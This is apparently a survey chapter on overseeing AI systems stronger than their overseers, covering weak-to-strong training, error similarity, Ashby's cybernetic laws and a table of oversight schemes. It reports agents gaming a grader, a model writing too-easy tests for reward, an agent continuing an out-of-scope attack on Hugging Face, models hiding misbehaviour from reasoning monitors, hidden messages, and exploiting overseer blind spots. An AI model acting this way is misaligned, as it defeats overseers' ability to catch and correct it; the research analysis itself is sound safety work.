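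Suppose developers want every answer written for specialists, but the supervisor's flawed examples lead the strong model to infer "write for specialists" 90 per cent of the time and "write for beginners" the other 10. A tenth of the new labels will then be for beginners, however many questions the model relabels. Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge on the right answers, by working backwards from how flawed examples distort the inference. They call it idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, so it shows that better methods could exist without providing a ready-made one.

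### When the supervisor is out of its depth

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on, but people overseeing a very capable system will often have to judge unfamiliar kinds of work. Jeon and colleagues tested a supervisor on unfamiliar data by having AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs, label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, tested separately, the student did worse than AlexNet.

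They also used photographs from wildlife cameras, microscope slides from several hospitals, and satellite images. In each collection, the supervisor's training data came from different places or times. Average PGR was 1.8 per cent, rising to 16 per cent with a method that trains the student on three supervisors at once and learns how much weight to give each. Changes of this kind did less damage in text, where ordinary training recovered between 11 and 50 per cent of the gap on shop reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, depending on the models.

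### Automating the search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, reported much higher figures. The researchers used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

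The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, checking mathematics and checking computer code. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much weaker there.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. The method was not the agents' best, but it had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original tests. It estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, partly from whether the strong model agrees. It then corrects the labels, trains the model on them and repeats. On Sonnet 4 it improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from noise. The model's untrained preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model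 knew, because they had tried only one simple way of asking.

The figure of 0.97 also depended on correct answers, which real oversight couldn't rely on. The agents never saw the answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a grader that had them, and keep whatever scored well. Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and submitting the one that scored best. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which made the supervisor unnecessary. The study therefore shows that AI agents can quickly find good weak-to-strong methods when someone can grade the results, but not that they could do so for a task that nobody can grade.

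### Why shared mistakes matter

A supervisor's labels can be useful even if many are wrong, as long as the errors form no pattern that the student can learn. If a supervisor mislabels a random 20 per cent of answers, the correct rule is still the best simple explanation of the labels. But if the supervisor consistently prefers long answers, the student can learn to prefer them too. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

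The student also needs to be right where its supervisor is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more two models' mistakes overlap than they would by chance. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5.

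If the two models made mistakes independently, the second would be right on 90 per cent of the questions the first got wrong, but with a similarity of 0.5 it would be right on only 45 per cent. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. The more similar a supervisor and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, and controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35. The students also learned things from their supervisors that training on correct answers hadn't brought out. Students were right on 42 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

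Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models on two tests. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. If this continues, a future model may gain less from another AI's supervision, and both may miss the same problems. The evidence is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model's mistakes less similar to another's without also changing its abilities. It also concerns only models supervising models, so it doesn't show how far people's mistakes overlap with those of a much stronger AI.

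### Two differences from human oversight

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. One is that the students had little practice at imitating their supervisors. GPT-4 learned from text written mostly by people, so it learned a great deal about what people say, including their mistakes, but probably learned little about the mistakes small models make.

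A student of human supervisors could therefore learn to answer as the supervisor would. Training favours this because if people label 80 per cent of examples correctly, a student that always gives the true answer matches 80 per cent of the labels, while one that perfectly predicts the labellers matches all of them. Although larger students have been found to copy fewer errors, they might copy more when the labels come from humans, because larger models are better at predicting people.

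The other difference is that the pretraining data already contained good answers to many of the tasks. One language task used simple science questions, and GPT-4 had almost certainly read similar questions with their answers. The weak labels may only have had to elicit what the model had already learned from human writing. Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability, so a model that can answer them must have learned to in some other way, such as by trial and error. Burns and colleagues expect that such knowledge could be harder to elicit.

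Burns and colleagues have some evidence that the method can work without such examples. DINO learned from unlabeled pictures, so it had never seen a correct classification before AlexNet began to supervise it, yet it far surpassed AlexNet. However, people can classify these pictures easily, so this does not test knowledge that people lack. For the problem of imitation, they suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. The children's mistakes would be human ones, and adults could check the results.

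### Confirming success without the answers

PGR can't be calculated for a task that nobody can grade, because measuring the ceiling requires a model trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues list some signs of success an overseer could look for instead. The student should sometimes disagree with its supervisor, its answers to related questions should be consistent, and training should not have changed it much. But a student can disagree with its supervisor and be wrong, and a student that had learned to imitate a consistent person would also give consistent answers.

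An overseer can measure the disagreement in the misfit theorem without knowing any correct answers, which seems to make it a better test, but the theorem applies only if the student can represent the truth. Suppose the two flats aren't identical after all, because one has a view that the student can't take into account, and the supervisor's valuations of £600,000 and £800,000 are exactly right. The labels are the same as before, the student still values both flats at £700,000, and the disagreement is still 1, but now training has made the valuations worse.

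*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that this problem is general. It constructs two situations with identical unlabelled data, supervisors and students, but a student that beats its supervisor in one does worse than its supervisor in the other. Without correct labels, no method of telling the two situations apart can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because comparing them shows only how their errors differ, not which errors they share.

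Asking another AI model to grade the student has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

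An overseer can use a limited number of correct labels to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. Li and Cai show that with five supervisors, the overseer has at most four unknown quantities to estimate, however complex the student is. Doubling the number of correct labels halves the upper limit on the expected loss from choosing the wrong weights. These results apply to students that learn in a simple, linear way, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data.

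An overseer could get some correct labels by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, running a laboratory test or checking a formal proof. Debate might supply better labels where none of these is possible. But questions that can be settled may differ from those that can't, so success on the first kind may not carry over to the second, just as good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Like ordinary tests, a random sample of correct labels can also miss rare but dangerous cases.

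## Which oversight schemes assume the overseer can predict

If overseeing a system required predicting it, nobody could oversee a system much stronger than themselves. Two well-known results from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, don't require an overseer to predict anything, though they seem to. The first is a law from the 1950s, often summarised as "only variety can destroy variety". The second is a 1970 theorem whose title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

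### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, and the regulator then selects a column based on that row. The cell where they meet is the outcome. The goal of regulation is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator has only three columns for nine rows, so it must use some column for at least three rows. Those rows give three different outcomes. In general,

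number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

So a regulator that wants the same outcome every time needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

An overseer who can only approve or reject has far fewer responses than an AI system has possible outputs. Ashby's law of requisite variety would severely limit such an overseer's control over outcomes, but it applies only when the same response to different outputs always leads to different outcomes. Rejection doesn't meet this condition if it always leads to the same safe default. For example, a filter that blocks payments above $100 gives every overpayment the same outcome, no payment.

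Ashby knew that some defences work this way. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without sensing any of them, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such passive protection by subtracting a buffering term, K:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured on a logarithmic scale so the division becomes subtraction. The page's example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons.

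Even a regulator like the fencer doesn't have to predict its opponent's move, at least in Ashby's game, because the regulator moves second. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with the information and responses it has when it acts.

Overseers can easily have too little of both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a control system could do from what it can do as currently set up. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but set never to run at full power. Similarly, an overseer may have the authority to stop an AI agent at any moment but check its records only once a week. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law qualitatively to audits and argues, without claiming a proof, that a single audit can't be the only oversight of agents that continually choose new courses of action.

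### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is how spread out they are and is zero if the outcome is always the same. They proved that, among the most successful regulators, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

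Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time. A thermostat cools the room on hot days and does nothing on mild ones. On cold days it heats the room or does nothing, at random with equal probability. The room is then comfortable five-sixths of the time and cold the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the thermostat does better if it always heats the room on cold days, which reduces the entropy to zero. Choosing at random between two responses that led to the same outcome would not raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity.

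The resulting thermostat follows a list with one response for each kind of weather. This list is all that the theorem means by a "model". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that the list could give the same response every time, in which case the regulator ignores the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so the regulator doesn't have to forecast anything.

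Several people have tried to repair the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) lets the regulator have imperfect information, and finds that the best simple regulator always gives the same response to the same information. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, asked when a regulator would need a model in the ordinary sense. His answer has four conditions:

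- the regulator has to make the best possible decisions
- it gets some information early and has to store it until more arrives
- it has to store as little as possible
- the later information can present it with so many different problems that any difference in what it had learned about the system could change the best decision

Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given the early information.

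An overseer who had to be ready for any question about an AI system would come close to meeting these conditions, but one who enforces a payment limit needs to know only the size of each payment. Most overseers can also settle for decisions that are good enough.

A comment on Wentworth's post criticises the use of entropy because a regulator that does nothing can achieve very low entropy. If streets tend to fill with rubbish, for example, doing nothing leaves them always full of it. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy meant good results. The distinction between low entropy and good results matters for an overseer because a system can be reliably harmful.

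Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a version of Conant and Ashby's theorem that covers every successful regulator. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop that holds a door open, for example, though its "beliefs" never change. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem meant designers had to build a model, but Virgo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from theirs.

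### Forecasting a choice and forecasting its consequences

Overseers of AI systems may be unable to predict what a system will choose, or what will happen after a choice they can already see. Similarly, a club player watching a chess engine may be unable to guess its next move and, once it has made a quiet move, may have no idea whether the move is good.

Großmann gives an example of a harmful consequence that an overseer could miss even after predicting every step the AI system took, because no knowledge of the system would reveal it. An AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins interact, and the work looks harmless. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same work could now help someone do harm.

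An oversight scheme assumes prediction if it works only when the overseer can forecast the choices of a system at least as capable as the overseer. Even a coarse forecast counts, such as "the system will not try to deceive us". The forecast is the explicit main result of some schemes and a tacit assumption of others, where the overseer relies on behaviour that nobody has checked.

| Scheme | What the overseer does | Forecast of the system's choices | What can go wrong |
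|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Infers behaviour in use from behaviour in tests | Assumes it openly | The system behaves differently in use |
| Safety case | Argues from evidence that a system will be safe in a particular use | Assumes it openly | The system does something the argument doesn't cover |
| Rating finished outputs | Judges an output that already exists | Does not need it | The overseer lacks information or misjudges the consequences |
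| Approving actions | Judges an action before the system takes it | Assumes it tacitly | An acceptable step leads to a harmful one |
| Reading written reasoning | Looks for harmful plans in what the system writes | Assumes it tacitly | The system leaves its real reasons out |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Gets the system to report what it knows | Does not need it | The system reports what the overseer would believe |
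| Proofs against a world model | Checks a proof that the system's actions are safe | Does not need it | The model of the world is wrong |
| Debate | Judges a narrow point in dispute | Does not need it | Neither debater can find the flaw |
| Amplification | Combines answers from copies of the system | Assumes it tacitly | The copies make mistakes the person can't see |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels some cases and relies on the trained system for others | Assumes it tacitly | The system learns the overseer's mistakes |
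| Capability limits | Restricts how strong a system may be | Assumes it tacitly | The measure of strength misses dangerous abilities |

### Testing and safety cases

People test a system before release to forecast what it will do afterwards. The forecast can fail if the system detects that it is being tested, or if real use involves situations the tests did not cover.

*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* (2025) argues that tests need more elaborate models as the property being tested gets more complex. Testing whether a program works may require a realistic copy of a computer system, while testing whether an AI system is honest requires assumptions about how it stores beliefs and turns them into actions. A reply to the post objects that the theorem has little to do with this difficulty, since hidden properties are hard to measure in any science. It recommends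 measuring simple things, repeating the test under many different conditions, and weakening the claim if the results change. This advice is sound, but the weakened claim may no longer justify a release.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments that AI developers could make, including that the system isn't capable of causing a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, and that it would behave well even if it could do harm.

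The argument from safeguards usually needs a forecast, even though it lets developers assume the worst about the system's intentions. Developers usually test safeguards by having people or AI models attack them. When those attacks fail, the developers predict that the system's own attacks would fail too, although the system may be more skilled than the testers. They can avoid this forecast only with a safeguard that works against every possible output, such as a payment limit.

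### Rating finished outputs

An overseer who rates a finished output can see what the system chose. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) examines what else a judge needs to see. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant looks at three passages and replies that they don't give enough information. An AI judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

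The most expensive of the three judges tested cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On one set of claims, the best judge scored 0.587 without the source material, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. The judges found 98 per cent as many errors with the most relevant 11 per cent of the source as with all of it.

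A weak overseer may therefore be able to make up for limited skill with better information. But some information, even if correct, can make a judge worse. In tests on news summaries, giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed most of that improvement.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can also be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that met 84 per cent of their requirements. The revised answers met 70 per cent after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, 87 per cent when they told the model to revise without giving it feedback, and 90 per cent when they gave it a correct list of failures.

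Kumar and colleagues based their study on Ashby's theory, but only 32 of the 81 numerical predictions they tested from it met the standard they had set in advance. Their measurements are therefore better evidence about what to show a judge than about the theory. They also concern errors that anyone with the source can recognise, which are easier to judge than work the overseer cannot understand.

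Research proposals can be hard to judge even when the judge can read them in full. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts more often than chance, but less often than people did, and newer models did no better in a later test. The judges had to decide which research would be worth doing, but they didn't need to predict the choices a proposal's author would make.

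### Approving actions in advance

Rating an action afterwards is too late if the action can't be undone. Großmann describes monitoring systems that check each action before it happens, others that review actions afterwards, and compromises that avoid some of the delay of checking first.

An overseer who approves actions in advance can see each proposed action, but may still have to predict actions the system hasn't yet proposed, because the value of one action can depend on what follows it. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database and asks for permission to shut down the old one. This may be sensible if the agent then finishes the move correctly, but disastrous otherwise. The overseer can avoid relying on such predictions by approving only steps after which it could stop the agent and leave things in an acceptable state. In this example, it could require the old database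 to keep running until someone has checked the new one, but many tasks can't be divided up this way.

Overseers can also use approval to train a system. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect their overseer to rate most highly after careful thought. The agent predicts the overseer's ratings, and the overseer only has to rate enough actions for the agent to learn from.

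Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for its effect on later rewards, so an agent can learn tricks that take several steps to set up. MONA rewards each step only for how useful the overseer expects it to be. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was scored on whether the program passed. The model learned to write tests that were too easy under ordinary training but not under MONA, where easy tests no longer earned it a later reward.

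The overseer in MONA still has to forecast where each step will lead, including what the agent might do next, but some forecasting mistakes are much less dangerous than in ordinary training. If the overseer doesn't understand why a clever step is useful, the agent won't learn to take it and will be less capable as a result. The training also doesn't reward the agent for a trick that works in a way the overseer didn't foresee. It can still reward a harmful step that the overseer mistakenly approves.

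### Written reasoning and latent knowledge

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer may be able to read a plan instead of having to predict it. Großmann quotes an OpenAI agent that took part in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. A person or program that read this reasoning in time could have stopped the agent.

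The overseer tacitly assumes that the system will keep writing down its reasons for acting. Großmann cites studies in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning encouraged it to conceal misbehaviour, and in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it. Agents can also hide messages to each other in ordinary text. Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. If a harmful choice needs little thought, the model may make it without writing anything suspicious.

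Another approach is to get the system to report what it knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system knows what happened, but a person watching the camera sees nothing wrong.

The overseer could train a "reporter", a program that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases in which they are sure of the answer. One possible reporter gives the answer that the system's internal state supports. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Both are right in every training case, so the training doesn't favour the first, which is the one the overseer wants. Their answers differ only when someone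 has made the camera show something false.

With an honest reporter, the overseer wouldn't have to predict the system, because it could ask about the consequences of each proposed action. Researchers can also look for the system's knowledge directly by training simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information inside a network. A probe trained on the same cases as the reporter could also learn to detect what a person would believe.

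### Proofs against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that people write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then check a proof that the AI system's actions keep the modelled world within that specification.

Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The world model describes how the grid responds to each action and how much demand could vary, and the specification sets voltage limits. If there is a valid proof that no line will exceed its limits, the overseer doesn't need to predict the system's choices, such as which power stations it will switch on. But the scheme relies heavily on predicting the consequences of those choices. If the world model leaves out the effect of a heatwave on the lines, the grid can fail despite a valid proof.

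Such a world model is much harder to write for a system that deals with people. If other AI systems of similar ability are involved, the model must either predict them or allow for anything they might do. The difficulty of predicting an equal then applies to those other systems instead of the one the overseer is checking. Großmann makes the related point that individually aligned systems can still form a harmful group.

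### Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training

A debate judge only has to evaluate a statement one of the debaters has made, not forecast what they will say. Amplification requires more trust, because a person who combines answers from ten copies of a model can't check all of them and so relies on the copies being right about questions nobody has examined. In doing so, the person makes a rough prediction about a system that may know more than they do.

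In weak-to-strong training, the overseer can label examples without predicting what the system will do. The overseer relies on a prediction later, when using the trained system for work that nobody can grade. People who train a system by debate or with MONA also rely on a prediction if they then leave it to work unchecked. A judge can use debate to evaluate a particular answer without predicting the system's behavior, but training with debate doesn't guarantee that the system will behave well when nobody is judging.

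### Limits on capability

An overseer could avoid some of these problems by limiting the capability gap. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

This requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. A model that split its probability equally among four words each time, including the correct one, would also have a perplexity of 4.

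Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

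The proposal doesn't ask anyone to predict a model's particular choices. But a limit protects people only if models below it can't do much more than overseers expect, so the proposal tacitly assumes that overseers can forecast what a model with a given score can do. If Kaplan is right about perplexity, two models with the same score could have very different capabilities. A better measure would make the forecast more reliable. The overseer would still need safeguards that work at the permitted level. A small gap makes several of the other schemes easier to use.

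### When the system predicts its overseer

A stronger system may be able to predict its overseer even though the overseer can't predict it. People are fairly predictable, and a model trained on their writing and judgements has plenty of evidence about them. An automated grader may be even more predictable, since it applies the same standards millions of times.

A system that predicts its overseer can help the overseer. An approval-directed agent has to predict what its overseer would want, and any useful assistant does this to some extent. But the overseer's approval can differ from the overseer's interests, and a system that predicts approval accurately can exploit that difference, like the reporter that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe.

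A July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests that training can push a model in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader wanted. The run they studied included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

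An overseer can make itself harder to predict by choosing at random what to check, as the verifier in an interactive proof does. But this hides only which work it will check, and the system may still know how the overseer will judge that work. If the overseer never notices a certain kind of fault, even when it examines all the work, a system that knows this could confine its faults to that kind. To catch them, the overseer needs a check that doesn't share the weakness.
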